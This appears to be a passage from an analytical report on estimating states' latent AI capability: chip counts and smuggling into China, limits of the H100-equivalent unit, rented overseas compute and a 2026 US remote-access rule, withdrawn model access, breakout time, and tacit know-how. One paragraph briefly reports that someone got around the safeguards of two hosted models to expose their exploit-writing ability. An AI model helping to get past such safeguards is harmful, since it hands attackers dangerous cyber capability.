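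The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, since Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Analysts have to convert chips to a common unit before adding them up, because chips differ in speed. Chinese customers legally bought almost 2 million foreign chips, but three quarters were H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

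The estimate for chips made in China is less certain. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk is unsure how many units some companies have shipped and how fast the chips are. The figure for smuggling is the weakest, with the top of its range seven times the bottom. ChinaTalk took an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, and used a simulation for 2025. The simulation draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and repeats this 200,000 times to produce a distribution of totals. Its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. ChinaTalk raised this by 30 percent, to 312,000, after news broke that US prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

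Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on evidence from both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

The first method starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 percent of that. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, but it considers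 anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

The estimated total depends largely on the guessed detection rate. Suppose 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips did reach China. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they detect 25 percent, it is 600,000, and if they detect 10 percent, it is 1.5 million.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each one handles. These inputs also span wide ranges. Reporting suggests that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Epoch AI averages the two. Averaging by itself raises the median and narrows the range, so the final range looks somewhat more precise than the evidence supports. Several cases also appear in both methods.

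Trade statistics provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the price and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100e. This supports the view that smuggling is large, but it covers only one route and isn't enough to choose between estimates of 400,000 and a million. C4ADS, a research organization, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips (C4ADS, 2026).

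Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, 23 percent more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000. The gap widens to 47 percent when measured in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and much faster B200s.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk reach similar totals for all chips inside China, at 1.8 to 1.9 million H100e, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and for Huawei from Epoch AI, and both smuggling models build on the one from CNAS. ChinaTalk also counts smaller Chinese chipmakers that Epoch AI leaves out, which happens to offset its lower figure for smuggling. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP per second at the end of 2025. This would be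 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if he meant 8-bit.

Bookkeeping mistakes can distort chip counts as much as smuggling does. Epoch AI's dataset counted some of Oracle's chips twice until April 15, 2026, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That is more than the median estimate for all chips ever smuggled to China.

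### Where H100-equivalents mislead

H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it is a better guide to training than to running finished models, which depends more on how quickly memory can supply data. The H20 rates low in H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. Arithmetic speed and the capacity to run models also grow at different rates. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6 times. An analyst estimating how many copies of a stolen model an actor could run should therefore count memory as well.

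The unit also ignores the links between chips, so it can overstate or understate what a group of chips can do together. In 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which had almost the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links. Each H800 still counts as one H100e. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, in contrast, partly makes up for its weaker individual chips by tightly connecting 384 of them, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72.

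Software affects how much of the rated speed a developer gets. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Software problems appear in the formula as lower utilization. At 20 percent utilization instead of 40, the same training run needs twice as much time or twice as many chips.

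Mixed chip types are a related problem. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to run well on another without adjustment. Combining Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba chips in a single training run would be even harder, and the run would tend to go only as fast as the slowest chips. Smuggled chips may be the hardest to combine, since many were sold in small lots to different buyers and Nvidia won't service them.

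Many chips are also already in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so most owners probably don't have large idle reserves. But a government could order a company to stop serving customers and use its chips for training instead, and the company could do so without buying anything. Customers would lose service, which outsiders would probably notice.

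These corrections can be much larger than the dispute over smuggling. The table below applies some of them to ChinaTalk's count. The share left after serving customers and the lower utilization are assumptions.

| What is included | H100e | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip inside China, at 40% utilization | 1,816,000 | 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Only the largest single type, Huawei's Ascend 910C | 499,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
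| Half of those, with the rest serving customers | 250,000 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same half, at 20% utilization | 250,000 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The training run in the first row is more than twice as large as the mid-2026 trend for frontier runs, and the one in the last row is a little smaller than Grok 4's. By comparison, using the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling instead of the bottom would less than double the total number of chips in China.

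Even the last row holds only if 250,000 H100e could work as one machine. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e, which could complete about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The site has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Developers can spread a run over several sites, so the largest site doesn't strictly limit the size of a run, but an actor with scattered chips has more work to do before it can use them in one run.

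Analysts can also estimate the number of chips from power capacity. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts those megawatts into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. The result depends heavily on that mix. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each, while Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Applying OpenAI's ratio to Horinger would overstate its computing power by a factor of almost two.

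### Memory, dies and chipmaking machines

A count of installed chips leaves out chips that an actor could soon get. By early March 2026, Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers and was waiting for Beijing to approve the imports, according to IFP, an American think tank. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so approval would have added the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, increasing China's stock of legally imported compute by more than half.

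Others exist only as parts. An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. A factory joins the parts in a step called packaging. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes two dies and about eight stacks of HBM, so the number that Huawei can make is the smaller of

dies ÷ 2 and HBM stacks ÷ 8.

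Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. China had also acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls on HBM. The dies were enough for 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million, so the dies set the limit. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs are about 1.1 million H100e, almost as much as China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025. Adding the two figures would count many chips twice, because Huawei turned much of this stock into chips that ChinaTalk already counts.

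As the foreign memory ran out, HBM became the constraint on Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make even a million AI chips that year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates that it will make 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100e. Half of those chips are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed to use slower memory that China can make in quantity. Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will supply about 240,000 others, close to the earlier forecast. The rest use leftover or smuggled foreign HBM.

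Huawei's workaround left the 950PR with half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, and Huawei intends the chip mainly for reading users' prompts, one stage of running finished models. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, about 25 times as much as Huawei.

Once the stocks are gone, production will depend on chipmaking machines. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected sanctions, and Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment that year. Chinese buyers also benefit because Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months later or not at all. The machines will take years to have their full effect. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

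The IAEA assigns different conversion times to plutonium metal, plutonium oxide and spent fuel, and AI hardware can be treated similarly. Installed chips can begin a training run within days. Dies and memory take months because they must first be packaged, tested and installed. Chipmaking machines affect how many chips an actor will have in later years. An analyst should therefore list these stocks separately, with a date for each, instead of adding them into one total.

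### Are chips like enriched uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most prominent proposal to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a license naming each chip's recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that chips were in their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would confirm that obsolete chips were destroyed. Chips could also check their own location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country. The main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its own chips for the same reason.

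They give three reasons for comparing chips to enriched uranium. Both are very hard to make. Both are physical objects, so governments can track them in a way that they can't track ideas or data. And the amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb.

The first two reasons are sound. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and nearly all these chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can track them through customs records. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a manufacturer can build a lock into a chip.

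The third reason is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But competent teams trained those models, so the correlation does not show what an actor with chips and no experienced staff could do. Chips also have no equivalent of the critical mass of uranium needed for an explosion, since half as many chips can complete the same training run in twice the time. Because uranium's threshold is physical, the IAEA can define a significant quantity of it and leave that definition unchanged for decades. A significant quantity of chips would depend on the length of the run and the chosen threshold, and would shrink as training methods improved.

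The comparison also fails because chips have no equivalent of the distinction between reactor fuel and bomb material. Turning fuel into bomb material takes time and requires equipment that inspectors can monitor, whereas the same chip can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. The American government tried to create something like a low-enriched grade by allowing exports of weaker chips such as the H20, but a large number of weak chips can match a smaller number of strong ones. If the 1.5 million H20s in China could all work together at 40 percent utilization, they would complete 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than was needed to train Grok 4. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest firmware that would stop a chip from training models without permission, or from linking up with unapproved chips. This would create a similar distinction between chips, as long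 as nobody could bypass the firmware.

Accounting for chips is also far less exact than accounting for plutonium. In 2025 the recorded and measured stocks at Japan's reprocessing plants differed by less than half a significant quantity of plutonium. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled to China differ by 1.3 million H100e, enough to train eight models the size of Grok 4 at once in 90 days. Licensing and inspection would reduce the uncertainty about new chips but do little to locate those already missing.

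Taking chips away from a developer after training limits how many copies of the model it can run, but the weights survive and can be sent to someone with other chips. Uranium is different because it remains in the weapon, so a government that seizes it disarms the owner.

This matters most for the small, hostile groups that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. A gray-market seller told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If they were H100s, one order could complete almost 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and the strictest treaty proposal would ban training runs at 10^24 FLOP. A terrorist group could also avoid training by downloading an open-weight model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. Uranium-style controls are therefore better suited to slowing a state that needs a hundred thousand chips than to stopping a group that needs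 a few hundred.

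## Assessing rented computing power and access to hosted models

A chip in a Malaysian data center may belong to a Singaporean company, train models for a Chinese one and be subject to Malaysian law. An analyst who adds together counts of chips by owner, user and location will count it three times. The owner, the user and the host country may each seem to have latent capability, but they could do very different things with the chip in a crisis.

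### Owner, tenant and host

The tenant, which rents the chips, can usually start a training run soonest. Its programs and data are already on the machines, so it can switch from serving customers to training without buying anything. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Cloud companies also run these developers' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may be unable to redirect that computing power to research. For OpenAI, the computing power used this way could equal up to a quarter of the company's own fleet.

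The owner of rented chips can lock the tenant out and use them itself. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, mostly or entirely for Anthropic. That is enough for about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the compute used to train Grok 4. If Amazon took the campus back, Anthropic would lose the capacity at once, but Amazon would not gain Anthropic's models or staff. Many owners have no team that could train a large model.

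The host state can cut off a site's electricity, seize the machines or order the operator to disconnect a foreign tenant. Britain and France have similar power over the 34 tonnes of plutonium that Japanese utilities store there. However, Japan cannot use that plutonium until it returns home, while a tenant can use chips abroad without moving them.

Sometimes a rental arrangement involves more than three parties. According to the *New York Times*, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of the case.

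A host state can easily block a tenant, but running seized chips is harder, and little public evidence shows how much harder. The chips would keep working unless their maker had built in a lock of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The host would need the operator's passwords and probably its staff, and it would have to do without the manufacturer's repairs and spare parts. The closest evidence comes from smuggled chips in China, which Nvidia won't service. According to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how easily other engineers can fix Nvidia hardware, and therefore how useful these chips are in large clusters. A seized cluster would probably run well at first and lose capacity as parts failed. It might last for one 90-day training run, if the host had people who could carry one out, but it would be a poor basis for years of development.

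The United Arab Emirates (UAE) may become the most important test of what a host state can do. It has an agreement with the United States for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, the finished campus would hold roughly 4.5 million H100e, more than twice as many as there are in China. But Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that in return the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and that the chips and much of the hardware expertise remain American. If the UAE seized the campus, it would almost certainly receive no more chips, and the ones it had would soon fall behind newer ones.

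### How much computing power China rents abroad

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies use 1,026,000 H100e in other countries (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of its 2.8 million total for China. If all of this computing power could work together, it would complete about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, somewhat more than the mid-2026 trend for frontier training runs.

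ChinaTalk's estimate starts with clusters dedicated to Chinese companies, most of them in Southeast Asia. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor involving the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and uses tender documents and news reports to set ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals and runs a simulation like the one it used for smuggling.

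ChinaTalk considers rented computing power the least certain part of its count. Smuggled chips can show up in indictments or mismatched customs records, but renting chips abroad was largely uncontrolled and left far fewer public records. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Even less is known about smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing these companies for capacity, but could not find out how many of the companies had agreed.

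The estimate for rented chips is less certain than the narrow published range makes it look. The top of that range is three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips. But the width of a simulated range depends on its assumptions, and the multiplier for undiscovered rentals is little more than a guess, so the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. One of its readers disagreed and has the better argument. The chips constantly exchange results during training, but they do so inside the data center. The developer only has to send in data and programs and collect the finished weights, which a short delay doesn't affect. Latency would matter if a company split one run between Johor and Inner Mongolia. The reader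 thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

In an early example, the Chinese company iFlytek could still rent Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties after the United States had barred it from buying them, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concludes that long-term rentals let Chinese companies train on chips they are not allowed to own. The main limit is probably that the million H100e are scattered across many sites and owners, so a single run can use only a fraction of them.

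### The American rule of November 2026

For nearly twenty years, the US government did not count providing cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiaries need a license to obtain advanced chips even outside China, as they have since 2023. But the same subsidiaries could rent those chips from someone else. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

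The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, then issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The fullest account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

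"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

In 90 days, 758 H100s could complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a frontier training run on the mid-2026 trend. To match Grok 4 in that time without anyone needing a license, a Chinese developer would have to rent just under the limit in about 210 data centers. But the rule counts data centers together if they are linked to share work as a unified whole. Chips at different sites need such links to train one model, so small rentals should not add up to a frontier run. These details could change, since Morrison Foerster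 advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites.

Suppliers and data centers must get a license, not the Chinese tenant. This duty also covers later changes of use, such as when an owner buys chips for a German customer and then gives them to a Chinese one. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

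The rule separately requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Another exemption covers recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements.

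Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The government also skipped the usual notice and comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though it is taking comments until January 19. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data center deals open to dispute.

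Other critics think American controls are still too weak. ABC News describes Senate bills that would have the Commerce Department track chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This gap is real, but a Chinese company would take a large risk by relying on it, because American officials could shut down those data centers more easily than any others.

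Companies reacted well before the February deadline. According to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. By early December, Nanos and colleagues were citing reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A tenant can therefore lose access, or at least the chance to expand, before any official refuses a license.

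SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese developers may move training to chips in China and use overseas chips to run finished models. This would slow them at first, but it would protect their training from a future American cutoff.

### What Moonshot's rented chips are worth

Outsiders rarely learn how much a developer depends on rented chips, but a Reuters report carried by The Business Times on November 26 gives one example. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said it expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

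If compute alone determined the release schedule, losing a share s of Moonshot's computing power would stretch the interval between releases from 6 months to 6/(1 − s) months, so an interval of 12 months implies that s is roughly one half. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies as a whole have about 36 percent of their computing power abroad, and losing that share would stretch the interval to 9.4 months. Moonshot may therefore rent a larger share than most, or its overseas chips may be better for training than those it can get at home.

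The delay would also accumulate. If Moonshot had been keeping pace with the leading American developers and each release still brought the same improvement, it would fall another six months behind every year.

These figures call for caution because the sources are unnamed and their motives are unclear. A source who opposes the rule has a reason to exaggerate the damage, while one speaking to investors might play it down. The forecast also assumes a complete cutoff, although the rule allows small rentals and licensed ones.

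The same story shows why the effect of compute is hard to isolate. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One source partly blamed American companies' defenses against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The source also said the new rule could push the release into 2027. But a developer that loses chips may find ways to need fewer of them. Z.AI has meanwhile released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models three or four times larger.

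### Losing a hosted model

When access ends, a customer who uses a hosted model is left with less than a tenant who rents computing power. The tenant can copy its model weights and data out of the data center before the rental ends, but the customer never has the weights.

Access to hosted models can end quickly, as it did in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 required a license for any foreign use of the two models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so everyone lost access. A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees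 from the license requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

Legal commentators described this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than against chips or weights. Companies that used the models through other cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to the developer. A ministry that buys the same model from two cloud companies therefore doesn't have two independent suppliers.

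Woodward and Rogoyski conclude, as Ward-Jackson and McBride do, that countries without a frontier developer should aim for assured access and a working fallback instead of trying to keep pace in training models. They recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model hosted domestically. Governments should store the weights themselves, because the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

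The infrastructure to run open-weight models as a fallback for government and critical services would cost an estimated tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with $3–5 billion for a 100,000-chip cluster for frontier training. The fallback would still need substantial hardware. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. It would also be weaker for some purposes. In a joint British and American government test of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of about 20 tasks.

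No domestic fallback can guarantee access to frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate assurances, such as published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation. They compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades.

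Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalizing from one case, in which access partly returned within weeks. But another withdrawal is more plausible because other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems, and even a brief loss of access would matter during a cyberattack.

### Breakout time with and without rented chips

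Rented computing power shortens a tenant's breakout time only until someone cuts off access. In Sagan's terms, a tenant can have a high degree of latency but almost no self-sufficiency. An analyst should therefore estimate the tenant's breakout time both with and without the rented chips.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100e and owns 50,000. A run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would take 90 days on the rented chips or 180 days on its own. If it loses the rented chips on day d, it can load its latest saved copy onto its own chips and continue at half the speed. The whole run then takes

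d + 2 × (90 − d) = 180 − d days.

A developer cut off on day 30 would finish training on day 150, and one cut off on day 60 would finish on day 120, assuming it kept a copy of the unfinished model outside the rented data center and could resume immediately. Moving from Nvidia to Huawei chips could add weeks or more. A developer with no chips of its own would have only the unfinished model.

The amount of notice matters as much as the number of chips. The American actions of 2026 gave very different amounts.

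| What the US government restricted | Time between announcement and deadline |
|---|---|
| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| New chip sales to data centers serving Chinese tenants | 3 days |
| Chips already being shipped on November 19 | About 5 weeks, with conditions |
| Existing rentals to Chinese companies above the threshold | About 3 months |

A tenant is at the threshold only if it could finish the run before anyone cut it off. In the example, a tenant with three months' notice could just finish, while one with no notice would need up to twice as long. Announcing a deadline could lead to an earlier breakout, because a tenant that had been using its chips to serve customers would have a reason to start training while it still could. A government trying to stop a particular run would have to act without warning, and would probably also cut off customers who weren't involved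 in the run.

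## Assessing trained staff and know-how

Two actors with the same chips and published papers can be years apart in AI capability if only one of them employs people who have trained a large model before. Skill is harder to count than chips, and the things outsiders can easily see, such as papers and citations, are poor measures of it.

### What people add

Publications leave out much of what a team needs to know to train a frontier model. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual report on AI, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it fully open for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Staff have to supply the missing knowledge, and a frontier training run draws on at least four skills.

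Large-cluster engineering means dividing a model and its data among thousands of chips so that few of them sit idle. Skilled engineers achieve higher utilization, so an inexperienced team needs more chips or more time for the same training run.

Data preparation means deciding what the model should learn from. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and staff have to remove duplicates and junk without losing useful data. Doing this well can save a lot of computing. Stanford HAI credits careful data selection for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Similar scores on a few benchmarks don't mean the two models are equally capable overall.

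In reinforcement learning, which comes after the initial training, developers give the model tasks and reward successful attempts. People have to devise tasks that the model can learn from and grading methods that it cannot cheat.

The fourth skill, fault diagnosis, becomes more important as clusters grow. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that means

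100,000 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ 55 failures a day, or one every 26 minutes.

If every failure stopped the whole run, the cluster would operate for a full hour without interruption only about one time in ten. Teams therefore save the unfinished model often and keep spare chips ready. It is worse when the model stops improving without anyone noticing and the run continues. The cause may be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a mistake in the code, and someone who has seen the pattern before may find it far sooner than a newcomer.

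### Whether know-how can be lost

Nuclear scholars have long disagreed about how much weapons design depends on the designers' personal knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design relies on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. They argued that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, because a state that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original invention.

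*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes evidence from the history of nuclear weapons for newspaper readers. Physicists on the Manhattan Project at first expected bomb design to be easy once they had the material, but the laboratory at Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

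The Soviet delay was partly due to having to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war, so Pakistan is a clearer case of the effect of missing know-how. According to press reports cited in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the program, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but is unlikely to stop it.

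Very few people had the deepest design knowledge. According to Dennis, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War, and its laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known counterevidence comes from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. In May 1964 it asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. None of them knew much about nuclear explosives. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half years.

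They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. A simpler uranium design would have taken much less time, but implosion appealed to them more as a challenge. Two Livermore reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

It is uncertain how well the bomb would have worked. The reviewers, who had better computer programs than the three physicists, thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. But according to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Government censors removed the key details from the published reports, and the Nuclear Museum regards the question as unresolved. Most likely, the design would have exploded, with a yield its designers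 could not predict well.

The experiment covered only design. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that anyone could make any material in any shape. All their tests were hypothetical, and they never cast explosives or machined plutonium. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, argues that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material and assembling the device without dying in the process. Livermore itself estimated that the plutonium works would cost $60 million to build and need several hundred people to run. The three physicists were also unusually able, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

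The experiment doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since they accept that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Talented newcomers can design a known type of weapon on paper, but building one takes practice, and improving on it takes more. Livermore's own designers had shown this a decade earlier. They began work in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, tried to build something completely different, and failed in their first two tests.

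In AI, this suggests that tacit knowledge matters more for a threshold that moves with the frontier than for a fixed one. A team repeating a two-year-old model can follow published methods and use public software that contains many of the old tricks. Dennis describes the same process in biology, where copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands" and laboratories now buy a machine that does it. At the frontier, much of the method is unpublished and some is still being worked out.

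AI developers can also learn faster than bomb designers could, because they can try an idea on a few chips and see the result within days, whereas nuclear tests were rare and expensive. But some faults appear only on very large clusters, and a team without one cannot practice fixing them.

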